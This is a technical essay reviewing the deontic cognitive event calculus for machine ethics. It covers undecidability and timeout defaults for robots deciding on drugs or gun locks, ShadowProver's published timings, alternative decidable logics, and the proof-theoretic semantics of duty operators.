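Now suppose a medical director many levels up has vetoed the drug. The ban then follows from the premises, and the search will find a proof of it if it runs long enough. If the time limit expires first, the robot again has no proof of a ban or of permission.

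| Rule | What the robot does when time runs out | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Act only on a proof of permission (2006) | Withholds the drug and calls a human | The patient stays in pain although nothing forbade the drug |
| Act unless the premises prove a ban (F1, permissive correction), counting a timeout as "no proof" | Delivers the drug | The robot breaks a ban that a longer search would have found |
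| Act unless the premises prove a ban, counting a timeout as "unknown" | Withholds the drug | The patient stays in pain although nothing forbade the drug |
| Act only on a proof that there is no ban (F1, strict correction) | Withholds the drug | The patient stays in pain although nothing forbade the drug |

The second row is the dangerous one, and it is also the easiest to program by accident. A programmer who implements it by writing "if the prover returns no proof, the condition holds" may not realise that there were other options.

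Refusing permission whenever a proof search fails can also be dangerous. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) simulates an AI that controls whether guns can fire. In the first simulation, the AI proves that a gunman's shot is forbidden, fails to prove that double effect overrides the ban, and locks the gun. Refusing by default makes sense there. In the second, the AI lets police shoot the attacker because this saves four officers. If the search for that override ran out of time, the same default would lock the police gun. The override also depends on F1 and F3b, so the AI can establish it only by confirming that certain proofs do not exist.

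### Conclusions that new facts can cancel

In ordinary first-order logic, a "yes" from the prover is final, because a proof remains valid whatever premises someone adds later. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord note in passing that their relation ⊢ is non-monotonic, which means that a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. They attribute this to the event calculus.

Suppose someone switches on a lamp at time 10. It is still on at time 15 unless someone switched it off in between, but premises rarely list everything that did *not* happen. Event-calculus reasoning therefore assumes that no events occurred beyond those the premises require. A standard way to do this is circumscription, which considers only the situations where as few events and effects as possible occur. *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (2026) describes how logicians first combined the event calculus with circumscription and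 later recast it as a form of logic programming. Under either approach, learning that someone switched the lamp off at time 12 cancels the conclusion that it is on at time 15.

This weakens the guarantee behind semi-decidability, because concluding that the lamp is still on now depends on there being no proof that somebody switched it off. Suppose a prover may assume that nobody switched the lamp off unless the premises prove that somebody did. Take any first-order formula X that does not mention the lamp, and add the premise "if X, then somebody switched the lamp off". The premises then prove that somebody switched it off exactly when X is provable by itself, so the prover may conclude that the lamp is still on exactly when X has no proof. A program that could confirm every such conclusion could also confirm, for every unprovable X, that X has no proof, which is impossible.

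Unrestricted default reasoning of this kind is therefore not even semi-decidable. This is also a problem for the cautious rule of 2006. If a proof of permission assumes that the patient's consent still stands, the prover must confirm that the consent has not been withdrawn, and it may be unable to do so.

This is a worst case, and people can often avoid it by writing the assumption out as ordinary premises, for example by stating that the only events are the ones on a given list. The trolley premises include axioms about what actions leave unchanged, so the group had already done some of this. If every such assumption is an explicit premise, first-order proof search can again confirm every "yes", but someone must revise the list whenever an unlisted event occurs.

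Event-calculus programs can search endlessly in practice. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, studied a simple bank account that opens with 10,000 and incurs a single fee of 10 if the balance falls below 1,000. Two withdrawals bring the balance down to 500. Their program could not answer any of their questions about the account, including what the balance was before the first withdrawal.

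The trouble came from treating time as continuous. To show that the bank charged the fee at some moment, the program had to rule out an earlier charge, then one earlier still, and so on through ever smaller intervals. Vašíček and colleagues solved the problem by adding a short delay before the fee, and they built a detector that stops the program when it enters such a chain. The difficulty also arises outside puzzles, since their examples include a real safety-critical system. The trolley simulations used discrete time, which avoids this particular problem.

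Giving up non-monotonic reasoning altogether would make a machine easier to analyse but worse at moral judgement, because it could never withdraw a verdict. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2018), in *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics*, deliberately chose non-monotonic reasoning because an extenuating circumstance or a newly discovered alternative can overturn a moral judgement.

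### Replies

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call themselves "cautiously optimistic" and suggest building a library of common proof patterns. They note that people who verify software or formalise physics routinely face and overcome undecidable problems. This is good evidence that undecidability need not prevent useful work. But an engineer verifying software can let a prover run overnight and, if it finds nothing, rewrite the specification or guide the proof by hand. A robot holding a painkiller has less time and nobody to reword its premises. Verifiers also mostly want to find proofs, whereas F1 and F3b require that no proof exists. The comparison therefore works better for checking a hospital's code before deployment than for decisions on the ward.

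Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) offer more direct evidence in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*. Their framework, LogiKEy, uses higher-order logic, which is more expressive than first-order logic and also undecidable. They applied it to European data-protection rules and to a theory by the moral philosopher Alan Gewirth, and concluded that undecidability "often does not hinder efficient experimentation".

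When someone enters a question from a decidable logic, LogiKEy translates it into a decidable part of higher-order logic, and the software passes suitable pieces to specialised solvers. Model finders search for counter-models at the same time, so when no proof exists, the user often finds out.

Their finding concerns people who design and test theories, and who can set aside a question they cannot settle. Benzmüller and colleagues also want an ethical reasoner to check an AI system's proposed actions before it acts, and "often" is a weak guarantee for that purpose. Their technique encodes modal operators through possible worlds, so DCEC could not adopt all of it without abandoning its own account of what the operators mean. DCEC's developers could still run a model finder on the first-order formulas that ShadowProver produces, in which plain symbols replace the modal ones. A counter-model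 would show only that the conclusion cannot be proved from the current formulas, since the modal schemata might still add one that completes a proof.

A third reply is to set a time limit and choose a safe default. The painkiller and police gun examples show that no single default is safe everywhere, but people can choose one for each kind of action. The robot could search at the same time for a proof that the action is forbidden and a proof that it is permitted, and treat "undecided" as a third verdict. It might then withhold the drug and page a doctor. This seems the best practical answer, and it would make the 2006 rule workable in a ward with staff on call. In the hardest cases, however, the robot would act on a default that somebody chose in advance rather than on a proof about the case.

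Any robot with a deadline needs such a default, even if its logic is decidable. A search that would finish in a thousand years is no more use to the patient than one that never finishes. This greatly weakens undecidability as an objection to DCEC in particular. Undecidability still means that the designers can't calculate in advance how long a search might take, and that a condition such as F1 is unsafe if the program treats the lack of an answer as a "no".

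The last reply is that moral thought needs expressive power, and that a logic with enough of it is undecidable. Govindarajulu and colleagues list four requirements for a logic of ethics. It needs operators for several attitudes and duties, and it must attach times to them, because it matters what an agent intended when it acted. It also needs quantifiers ("every" and "some") to compare actions and rank them by their consequences.

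Their remaining requirement is for beliefs about oneself *as* oneself. They use it to extend double effect to self-sacrifice, where an agent may use harm as a means if it knows that the harm falls only on itself. Someone who reads that "the officer in room 4" will be hurt, without realising that the room is their own, lacks the knowledge that the exception requires.

These are reasonable demands, but most of them do not lead to undecidability. Decidable logics with operators for belief and duty exist. Quantifying over a fixed list does not cause undecidability either, since "every patient on this ward" can become a statement about each of twelve named patients. The problem arises when the number of individuals or moments has no limit. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord want to allow this, and suggest, for example, that the horizon for counting consequences could be infinite. But their published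 trolley cases do not use an infinite horizon, so the group has yet to show a moral problem that needs an undecidable logic.

DCEC also fails to meet some demands of moral thought. The complete double-effect test can't be written in its formal language, because the test refers to what is provable. The 2017 version therefore can't directly express that one agent knows another's action is permissible under the doctrine of double effect.

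### Logics in which every search ends

Fixing the objects and times in advance is one way to guarantee an answer. IBM's *Commonsense Reasoning with the Discrete Event Calculus Reasoner* (2005) presents an open-source program that converts event-calculus problems into satisfiability problems, in which a solver looks for an assignment of true and false to a finite set of variables that meets every constraint. Thirty fluents at 25 moments, for example, become 750 variables. To test whether a conclusion follows, the solver adds its negation to the constraints. If no assignment meets them all, the conclusion follows. Any assignment that does meet them is a counter-model. The solver can always finish because the number of assignments is finite.

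The trolley scenes would fit this format, but DCEC's operators would not carry over. A programmer could avoid the contradiction in the murder case by giving each belief its own variable, but would then have to add a constraint for every inference that an agent might draw from its beliefs.

Deontic STIT logics, where STIT stands for "seeing to it that", keep an operator for duty and are decidable. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives a search procedure for them that always ends in either a proof or a counter-model. The procedure builds up possible situations step by step and checks whether a new one repeats an earlier one. The paper shows that without this check, the search can run for ever on a formula as short as "agent 1 could see to it that p, or agent 2 could see to it that q". These logics are close relatives of the logic in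 the 2006 hospital example, so in moving to DCEC the group replaced a decidable logic with an undecidable one.

In one of their examples, Yara has promised to return a hammer by noon. Walking would get her there on time, and the program checks whether she has a duty to walk. The search ends with a counter-model in which she arrives on time by other means. If walking is the only way to arrive by noon, the search ends with a proof that she ought to walk. Yara can also ask whether she may take the car, and the program checks whether her duties imply that she ought not to. F1 involves this kind of question too, and in Yara's case a program can confirm that no ban exists.

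Lyon and van Berkel get this guarantee by using a much less expressive language. It has no quantifiers, and they leave time, knowledge and conditional duties to future work. Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon requires conditional duties, and the false-belief task requires beliefs that can differ from the facts. The guarantee can also be of limited use in practice, because for STIT logics with several agents, even without duties, the worst-case search time grows at least exponentially with the length of the question. Lyon and van Berkel had not yet built a prover based on their procedure.

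Logic programming offers a third route. The 2018 system by Berreby and colleagues uses answer set programming, in which a solver computes the sets of facts that a list of rules supports. Their rules run over a finite number of time steps and handle defaults directly, so a fluent persists unless an event ends it. The system can also represent omissions and distinguish causing harm from enabling someone else to cause it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord objected that earlier logic-programming models of double effect lacked intensional operators for knowledge, belief and intention, and the 2018 system lacks them too. Logic programming alone does not guarantee an answer, since the bank-account program was also an answer set program. The 2018 system is guaranteed to produce one because its lists of objects and times are finite.

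| Approach | Why the search ends | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Event calculus by satisfiability solving | There are finitely many true-or-false variables | Unlisted individuals, unlimited time, and rules for reasoning about beliefs and duties |
| Deontic STIT | The procedure detects repeated situations | Quantifiers, time, knowledge and conditional duties |
| Answer set programming over finite time steps | The rules have finitely many instances | Unlisted individuals, unlimited time, and operators for knowledge, belief and intention |

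For a robot that delivers drugs on one ward, a list of patients, staff and time slots may well be enough, and the hospital would then know that its software can answer every question. The case for DCEC is stronger where a duty depends on what one person believes about another's knowledge, such as whether a patient who consented knew that the doctor had doubts. None of these three systems, as published, can reason about such beliefs.

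## How fast is the proof search, and what do the published timings show?

The group's published run times for ShadowProver range from about 0.05 seconds to two minutes. The largest problem whose size they state has 39 premises, so all these figures come from small cases.

### How shadowing works

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord built ShadowProver around SNARK, an existing prover for first-order logic. They rejected two simpler ways of using such a prover. One treats "knows" as an ordinary predicate, which is fast but leads to the contradiction in the murder case. The other writes out all of DCEC's proof rules as first-order formulas, which is accurate but "excruciatingly slow". They give no timings for this slower method, so it is unclear how much time ShadowProver saves over it.

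Their method, shadowing, hides the modal formulas from the first-order prover. The murder case has three premises (again leaving out times):

- K(a, Killer(owner(knife)))
- ¬K(a, Killer(Moe))
- Moe = owner(knife)

Suppose someone asks the program to prove Killer(Moe). It proceeds as follows.

1. It replaces each modal formula with a plain symbol, its "shadow". The premises become S1, ¬S2 and Moe = owner(knife).
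2. It calls the first-order prover, which fails, because none of these formulas mentions a killer.
3. It applies the modal rules to the original premises. Knowledge implies truth (schema R4), so the first premise yields Killer(owner(knife)), and the program adds this to the list.
4. It makes new shadows and calls the first-order prover again. The added formula has no modal operator, so it stays as it is. The prover replaces owner(knife) with Moe and proves Killer(Moe).

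S1 and S2 are single symbols that contain no names, so the equation has nothing to replace inside them and the contradiction does not arise.

To find what follows from an agent's beliefs, the program runs the same procedure on the believed formulas alone, then puts the belief operator back in front of the results. In an example from Govindarajulu and colleagues, John believes that he is happy and believes that he is smiling, and the goal is to prove that he believes the conjunction of the two.

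### Where the search can grow

The modal rules in step 3 can produce a very large number of formulas. For example, if φ is common knowledge, DCEC lets the prover derive any chain of the form "a knows that b knows that c knows that φ". Three agents give 81 chains that are four agents long. Each "knows" also has its own time, so ten possible times raise the count to 810,000, and nearly all of these chains are useless for any particular question. Some versions of the calculus limit how deeply operators can nest. The 2019 sketch of the algorithm applies "any applicable" modal rule and does not explain how the program avoids irrelevant ones.

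Every failed round also leads to another first-order search over a longer list of formulas. No program can always recognise that a proof does not exist, so any of these searches may run until a time limit stops it.

Counterfactual statements, such as "if the agent were in a different situation, it would not do this", are even harder to prove. The program looks for a subset of the premises that is consistent with the "if" part and, together with it, implies the rest of the statement. In the worst case it must try every subset, which means 32,768 subsets for 15 premises and about 550 billion for the 39 premises in the switch case. The program can skip many subsets because any part of a consistent set is also consistent, but this does not improve the worst case.

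### The 2017 trolley timings

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord timed the two trolley cases in stages.

| Stage | Switch case (39 premises) | Push case (38 premises) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| F1, F3a and F3b | 0.57 s for both cases together | (included at left) |
| F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Everything together took about 4.2 seconds, and nearly three quarters of that was spent on the simulations, which use the event calculus to supply the utilities for F2 and involve no beliefs or duties. The conditions about bans and intentions, which do need modal reasoning, took just over half a second for both cases. That is quick, but the agent in these cases has very little to reason about. It knows what situation it is in and believes that it has one duty.

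F1 (as worded) and F3b hold only if certain proofs do not exist, so the 0.57 seconds must include searches that found nothing. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do not report whether SNARK ran out of formulas to derive, which would establish that no proof exists, or stopped at a time limit.

They also do not explain why F4 took nine times as long in the switch case. The reason may be that the push fails as soon as the program finds one harm that serves as a means, whereas the switch passes only after it has checked every combination of good and bad effects.

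### Later timings

Members of the group have since timed several other tasks. *Toward Cognitive and Immersive Systems* (Peveler, Govindarajulu and colleagues, 2017) uses DCEC without its duty operator in a room that tracks its occupants' beliefs. One person leaves, and another changes the plan for stacking blocks. When the first person returns and acts on the old plan, the system tells him about the new one. The paper says the approach "scales fine to larger numbers" but gives no figures for a larger case.

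In their work on counterfactuals, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord timed the two parts of F5, the condition that the agent would rather not be in the dilemma. They also built 16 small test problems, each with one true and one false counterfactual. Bringsjord and colleagues timed the two gun simulations, in which an AI locks a gunman's weapon and leaves a police weapon unlocked.

The most recent figures come from Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*. In their scenario, an AI advises soldiers on whether to destroy a former hospital after drones and a radar operator send conflicting reports about who is inside. ShadowProver works out what the AI should believe about each report.

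| Task | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Room corrects an outdated belief | 3 blocks, 2 people | 0.748 s on average |
| F5, the agent wishes the situation were different | Trolley cases with added axioms | 0.78 s |
| F5, the agent believes it would then act differently | Trolley cases with added axioms | 8.378 s |
| True counterfactuals | 16 problems, 2 to 15 premises | Mean 2.496 s, longest 11.14 s |
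| False counterfactuals | The same 16 problems | Mean 19.7 s, longest 120.67 s |
| Lock the gunman's weapon | Not stated | Under 1 s |
| Leave the police weapon unlocked | Not stated | 3 s |
| Assess one report about the hospital | 4 reports, timed separately | 2.87 to 3.82 s |

The second part of F5 alone took about twice as long as all the 2017 measurements combined. The 2017 figures leave out F5, so they considerably understate the time needed to check the whole doctrine.

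The hospital scenario used a simpler calculus, with operators only for belief and common knowledge, but each report took several times as long as the 2017 checks of F1, F3a and F3b. This shows how hard it is to predict one run time from another, but not that the simpler logic is slower, because the computers may have differed.

Whether three seconds is fast enough depends on the job. A hospital robot could take that long to decide whether to deliver a painkiller, but a police officer under fire could not wait that long for a gun to unlock, so the AI would need to decide before the officer pulled the trigger.

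The group has published timings for only one set of searches that were bound to fail, those on false counterfactuals. These took eight times as long on average as the searches on true counterfactuals, mainly because of timeouts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expected this and included the false counterfactuals only as a sanity check, saying that such questions would not be common in use. But failed searches in general are common in this approach to ethics, since every permissible action has to pass F3b. The eightfold gap probably overstates the problem for F3b, because F3b does not require a search through subsets of the premises.

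Time limits can also affect whether an answer is correct. The counterfactual program tests whether a set of formulas is consistent by trying to derive a contradiction from it for a fixed time, and treats the set as consistent if it finds none. If the limit is too short, the program could accept a contradictory set and then "prove" a false counterfactual. It could therefore give different answers on a slow computer and a fast one.

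### What the timings leave out

The main gap in the published timings is that none of these papers shows how run time changes as premises are added. Even for the 16 counterfactual problems, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report only the mean, shortest and longest times, without matching them to the number of premises. In 2006 the group predicted that no application would need more than four million formulas, but that limit is about 100,000 times the number in the switch case.

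The only hardware these papers describe is "an Apple laptop", used for the gun simulations. Bringsjord and colleagues add that nobody had optimised the program for those cases, so it may be easy to speed up. But the group chose and encoded all the test problems itself, and nobody else appears to have published a rerun.

A rerun should be possible, because the group has put the prover and the trolley axioms online. The RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* is a minor nuisance to install because, according to its installation notes, it requires Java 8, a version from 2014, and has failed on newer ones.

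Comparing ShadowProver with other provers is harder. Govindarajulu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that direct comparison was impossible because no similar system existed for DCEC. They planned to isolate parts of the calculus that other provers could handle and compare results on those, but no such benchmark seems to have followed. The RAIR Lab's *Computational Reasoners* lists a second prover, TALOS, for a version of the calculus called DCEC*. TALOS uses a different first-order prover, SPASS, so the lab could at least have run its own two programs on the same problems.

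### Does the prover find every proof?

A fast proof search is of little use if its answers are wrong. In 2019, Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved that their algorithm was sound and complete, and no later proof seems to have appeared. In their 2021 hospital paper, Bringsjord and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to describe a calculus of this kind as sound or complete. Those terms usually compare what a logic can prove with what is true in its models, and the group does not use models to give its modal formulas meaning.

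This leaves open whether ShadowProver returns only proofs that DCEC's rules allow, and whether it finds all of them. Govindarajulu and colleagues meant this in 2019 when they referred to soundness and completeness "with respect to a core inference system".

The algorithm as printed may be incomplete. Suppose Ann is a nurse and, for every nurse x, the robot knows that x is trained. DCEC's ordinary rule for "every" gives K(robot, trained(ann)) in one step. Shadowing, however, replaces K(robot, trained(x)) and K(robot, trained(ann)) with two different symbols. The first has no place for x, so the first-order prover cannot connect the two. The working program may have another way to make this step, but the sketch does not describe one.

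Missed proofs are a bigger worry than incorrect ones. A second, simpler program could check each proof that ShadowProver returns and reject any with an invalid step, but it would have nothing to check if ShadowProver missed a proof. A robot that acts unless it can prove that an action is forbidden would then take the forbidden action, and nobody would see an error.

### Calling the slow logic less often

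The group's 2014 architecture offers one answer to complaints about speed. It runs DCEC only on cases that a quick first layer flags and that a second layer, which looks for similar past decisions, fails to settle. A robot that spends most of its day carrying linen would rarely need the prover. In the slides by Bringsjord and Giancola, the first layer is modelled on UIMA, the software framework behind IBM's quiz-playing system Watson.

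This would probably reduce the average delay a great deal, but it would do less for the longest delays, because unfamiliar cases would still reach DCEC. The fast layers can also make mistakes. If yesterday's patient could have a painkiller and today's looks similar, the second layer may confidently approve the drug without passing the case to DCEC, which would have found a new veto. The robot therefore has a proof only for the decisions that reach the third layer, and the slides give no error rates for the earlier layers.

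The design also fits poorly with the group's later hospital paper. Bringsjord and colleagues argue there that a robot's ethical controls are guaranteed to stay in force only if all its software must comply with an ethical layer in the operating system. If that layer has to prove something before each action, speed matters for routine actions too.

### Better provers and computer-checked mathematics

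Another option is to replace SNARK. The RAIR Lab's *snark* provides a modified version of a 2012 release. Vampire, a first-order prover still being developed, can also show that some formulas are *not* theorems and can build finite models, which would turn some timeouts into definite answers. Govindarajulu and colleagues chose SNARK partly because it handles simple arithmetic and is easy to extend, and they planned to try other provers. A better first-order prover would speed up each round, but it would not reduce the number of formulas that the modal rules add. Reducing that number requires choosing more carefully which rules to apply, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord suggest hand-built or learned heuristics to improve their counterfactual search.

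Machine proof has advanced greatly since these papers appeared. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

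DCEC could use the same division of labour as that project. Someone could define the calculus's formulas and rules in Lean and let any program, including a learned one, search for proofs. A poor search program would waste time, but Lean's checker would reject its faulty proofs, which would largely remove the worry about ShadowProver's soundness.

The speed of such a system on moral questions is much less certain. Alpöge and Claude did not need an answer in time to treat a patient, and an AI can learn from the large library of Lean proofs that mathematicians have written, while few DCEC proofs exist. Lean also certifies proofs that somebody has already found. If a robot needs to know that no ban applies, and it searches for a proof of a ban without finding one, the checker has nothing to certify unless someone has rewritten the question so that the robot must prove the action is permitted.

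## What do the calculus's formulas mean?

A program can check every step of a DCEC proof even if no one has settled what "knows" or "ought" means. But people who act on a robot's proof need to know what it establishes, and DCEC's designers disagree with most modal logicians about this.

### Worlds or rules

The usual account of modal operators is possible-worlds semantics. A model contains a set of possible situations, or worlds, and a relation for each operator that picks out the relevant worlds. A nurse knows that a drug is safe if it is safe in every world compatible with her information. A robot ought to lock a door if the door is locked in every world where the robot does what it should.

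*Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) builds this idea into the situation calculus, which, like the event calculus, describes how actions change the facts. The duty to have door d locked in situation s becomes (∀s′) O(s′, s) ⊃ locked(d, s′), which means that the door is locked in every situation s′ that is acceptable from the standpoint of s. O is an ordinary relation between situations, whereas DCEC's O is an operator. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that DCEC could use the situation calculus instead of the event calculus, so their interest in action and time does not by itself force them to give up possible worlds.

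The RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* describes a logical system as a triple ⟨L, I, S⟩: a formal language, a set of inference schemata and a semantics. A cognitive calculus such as DCEC adds mental operators to L, removes S and extends I. An operator then means whatever its rules let people prove with it. This approach is called proof-theoretic semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, its most specific root is a remark by the logician Gerhard Gentzen in the 1930s that the rules for introducing a symbol define it. DCEC removes only part of S. Formulas without modal operators keep their standard semantics, so words like "and" and "every" still get their meaning from models, and only modal operators such as "knows" and "ought" get their meaning from proofs.

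### The case against possible worlds

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), in *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, accept possible worlds for necessity and possibility but reject them for attitudes such as knowledge. They call possible worlds "not cognitively realistic" and add that knowledge requires a justification, which possible worlds can hardly capture.

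The objection about justification has merit, because the set of worlds compatible with a nurse's information does not record why she believes what she does. But DCEC's formula K(a, t, φ) has no place for a reason either. A proof may show the reason if the prover derived the nurse's knowledge from something she perceived, but not if a premise simply states that she knows. Justification logic, a separate tradition, includes the reason in the formula and also has possible-worlds models.

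A better-known complaint about the basic possible-worlds account is that it makes people logically omniscient. Suppose the nurse knows φ, and ψ follows from φ. Then φ is true in every world compatible with her information, and ψ is true in every world where φ is, so the account implies that she knows ψ too, however long the proof. Real people often miss consequences of what they know, so the complaint is fair. But it is a reason to prefer DCEC only if DCEC's own rules avoid the same result.

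Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's most original argument concerns the word "if". A standard semantics says that a valuation makes φ → ψ true if and only if, *if* it makes φ true, then it makes ψ true. The italicised "if" has no truth table because it is part of the reasoning of the person applying the definition. Models therefore presuppose inference, so a theory of meaning might as well begin there.

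This is a good reason to doubt that models could explain inference away, but a weaker reason to do without them, since a person who already knows how to reason can still learn from a model. The semantics Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proposed in the same talk also relies on clauses of this kind.

### What stops a bad rule?

In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", to embarrass the view that rules alone give meaning. It has two rules:

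- From A, infer "A tonk B".
- From "A tonk B", infer B.

The connective "tonk" has two inference rules. The first, borrowed from "or", lets one infer "the patient is asleep tonk the drug is safe" from "the patient is asleep". The second, borrowed from "and", lets one then infer "the drug is safe". Each rule is harmless when used with its original connective, but together they let one infer any statement from any other.

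Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that a definition by rules must be conservative, meaning that adding a symbol must not make new conclusions provable among formulas that do not contain it. Other logicians require harmony, under which the rules for using a symbol should allow no conclusions beyond those already supported by the grounds for introducing it. Tonk fails both tests, so requiring either one protects proof-theoretic semantics from Prior's example.

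Govindarajulu and Bringsjord set a looser condition for extending DCEC: "as long as a new construct has appropriate inference schemata, the extension is sanctioned". They do not define "appropriate". ShadowProver accepts arbitrary new rules, so a user could add the rules for tonk.

DCEC's rules for intention fail Belnap's test. Together, R14 and R13 allow "the robot applies traction" to be derived from "the robot recognises its duty to apply traction", and no rule allows this without the intention operator. Intention is thus somewhat like tonk, although it permits such inferences only from duties that agents recognise.

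One published rule is as destructive as tonk. R10 should tell us that if several premises jointly imply φ, then φ also follows when we assume them one after another. But the tables from both 2014 and 2017 end the rule with a different letter:

[φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ → φ] → [φ₁ → … → φₙ → ψ]

Nothing connects ψ to the rest of the formula. If φ is the same as φ₁ and φ₁ is any provable truth, every statement ψ becomes provable. The ψ must be a misprint for φ. Readers can tell because the group kept the arrow's truth-table semantics, under which the printed formula is false in some cases. A similar misprint in a rule for "ought" would be much harder to identify, because the rules are supposed to be the meaning of "ought".

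### Showing why an inference fails

Suppose a robot ought to deliver a painkiller if the patient is in pain. It should not follow that the robot ought to deliver it if the patient is also allergic to it, and one can use a model to show why.

Benzmüller and colleagues use Lennart Åqvist's system E, a logic of conditional duty whose models rank worlds from better to worse. "ψ is obligatory given φ" is true if ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. In the best worlds where the patient is in pain, the patient has no allergy and the robot delivers the drug. In the best worlds where the patient is both in pain and allergic, the robot withholds it. This ranking is a counter-model, and it shows that the allergy matters because it changes which option is best.

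The inference fails in DCEC too, but only because none of the 2017 rules adds a condition to a duty, which anyone can check by reading them. The list provides no reason why such a rule *should* be absent, and if a later version included one, the official semantics would provide no grounds for rejecting it.

In their 2019 talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tried to provide more. They gave a semantics for a fragment with "not", "or" and belief, but without quantifiers, times, knowledge or duties. A structure contains a set of formulas without belief operators and assigns each agent a further structure, which represents the agent's beliefs. Four clauses then say when a formula holds in a structure:

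- A formula without belief operators holds if the set proves it.
- B(a, φ) holds if φ holds in the structure assigned to a.
- "Not φ" holds if φ does not.
- "φ or ψ" holds if at least one of them does.

Two inference rules, one for ordinary formulas and one for beliefs, have been shown to be sound, meaning that their conclusions hold whenever their premises do.

The clauses conflict, however. An empty set proves neither "it is raining" nor "it is not raining", so neither holds under the first clause. But under the clause for "not", "it is not raining" holds because "it is raining" does not. Restricting the last two clauses to formulas that contain B would remove this conflict but leave another problem. If the robot medic does not believe that the Marine expects help, the clause for "not" makes the medic believe that the Marine does *not* expect help. An agent could never have no idea what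 someone else believes, which is awkward for a calculus descended from a study of the false-belief task. This was a workshop talk about work in progress, and the speakers deferred results for more operators.

### What follows from an "ought"?

If rules fix meaning, then the meaning of O lies in the very few rules that mention it. The 2014 list comes from the slides by Bringsjord and Giancola, and the belief-and-goal rule comes from the theorem-proving paper by Govindarajulu and colleagues.

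| Version | Rule for O | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | R14 | If a duty is real, and the agent believes both in the duty and in its condition, the agent knows that it intends the act. |
| 2014 | R15 | If φ ↔ ψ, a duty given φ is also a duty given ψ, and the reverse. |
| 2017 | R14 | The same as R14 in 2014, with small changes. |
| 2019, theorem proving | I_O | If the agent believes in the duty and in its condition, it has the act as a goal. |
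| 2019, semantics talk | A proposed definition | O(a, φ, ψ) means B(a, φ) → K(a, I(a, ψ)). |

In the 2017 version, then, the only thing that follows specifically from a duty is an intention, and only in an agent that recognises the duty. No rule derives a duty from anything else, so people must put duties into the premises, either directly or as part of what some agent knows. For example, if the robot ought to treat the Marine and can reach him only by crossing a road, it doesn't follow that the robot ought to cross the road. Lyon and van Berkel's deontic STIT logic does allow this kind of inference. If Yara ought to arrive by noon and can do so only by walking, then she ought to walk.

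Nothing in the published rules distinguishes a moral duty from a programmed setting. If "ought to" were replaced with "is programmed to", R14 would mean that an agent which is programmed to act in certain conditions, and believes both that it is so programmed and that the conditions hold, knows that it intends to act. That is at least as plausible as the original. The double-effect condition F1 gives O a second use, because a ban in the premises rules an action out, but a programmed restriction could do the same.

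Logicians call the step from a conditional duty and a fact to an actual duty "detachment". In their introduction to a journal issue, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) describe a survey that compares deontic logics by their patterns of detachment, focusing on proofs instead of semantics. So one can judge a deontic logic by its rules alone, as the logicists want. DCEC is unusual by that standard because it detaches an intention and never a duty.

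R15 also permits some unwelcome inferences. Two statements that both happen to be true are equivalent in the ordinary sense of ↔, so if the Marine is bleeding and it is raining, R15 as printed turns the duty to treat him given that he is bleeding into a duty to treat him given that it is raining. System E has a similar rule but requires the two conditions to agree in every world. The 2017 list omits R15 without explanation.

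The definition from the 2019 talk fares worst. Read with the ordinary "if", it has these consequences:

- A robot that does not believe the Marine is bleeding has every duty conditional on the bleeding, including a duty to treat him and a duty to walk away.
- A robot that believes he is bleeding but has no intention of helping has no duty to help.
- A self-driving system that knows it intends to hit dogs ought to hit them.

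Govindarajulu and Bringsjord called this "sort of" a solution, and it would be unfair to treat it as their settled view. But they have published no better account of what makes an "ought" true.

### Chisholm's surgeon again

The standard test for a deontic logic is Chisholm's puzzle. In it, Jones neglects his duty to operate on a patient, and so ought not to tell the patient that he will operate. DCEC's two-place obligation operator, O, avoids the contradiction that the puzzle usually produces.

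The puzzle leaves open whether Jones is aware of his duty. Suppose he is, and suppose the duty to operate depends on the patient's needing the operation, which he also believes. Let everything happen at one moment, because R13 in the 2014 table places the action at the time of the intention. Then:

1. Jones knows that he intends to operate, by R14.
2. He intends to operate, because knowledge implies truth.
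3. He perceives that he operates, by R13.
4. He knows that he operates, because perception gives knowledge.
5. He operates, because knowledge implies truth.

But he does not operate, so the premises are contradictory. Although the calculus can describe a surgeon who neglects a duty he has never heard of, it cannot consistently describe one who knows his duty and goes home, which is the case in which most people would blame him. In 2006 the group listed such violations by humans among the things a robot must handle sensibly.

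The group's study of weakness of will has the same problem. Its 2014 definition requires an agent to believe that it ought to do one thing while knowingly doing another that rules out the first. If the agent really has the duty and believes that the duty's condition holds, the same five steps prove that the agent did its duty after all.

Dropping R13 would stop the argument at step 2. Jones would then intend to operate. If he believes that he will not operate and recognises the corresponding duty, he would also intend not to tell the patient. These intentions are consistent, but they are poor advice for someone who may still change his mind and operate.

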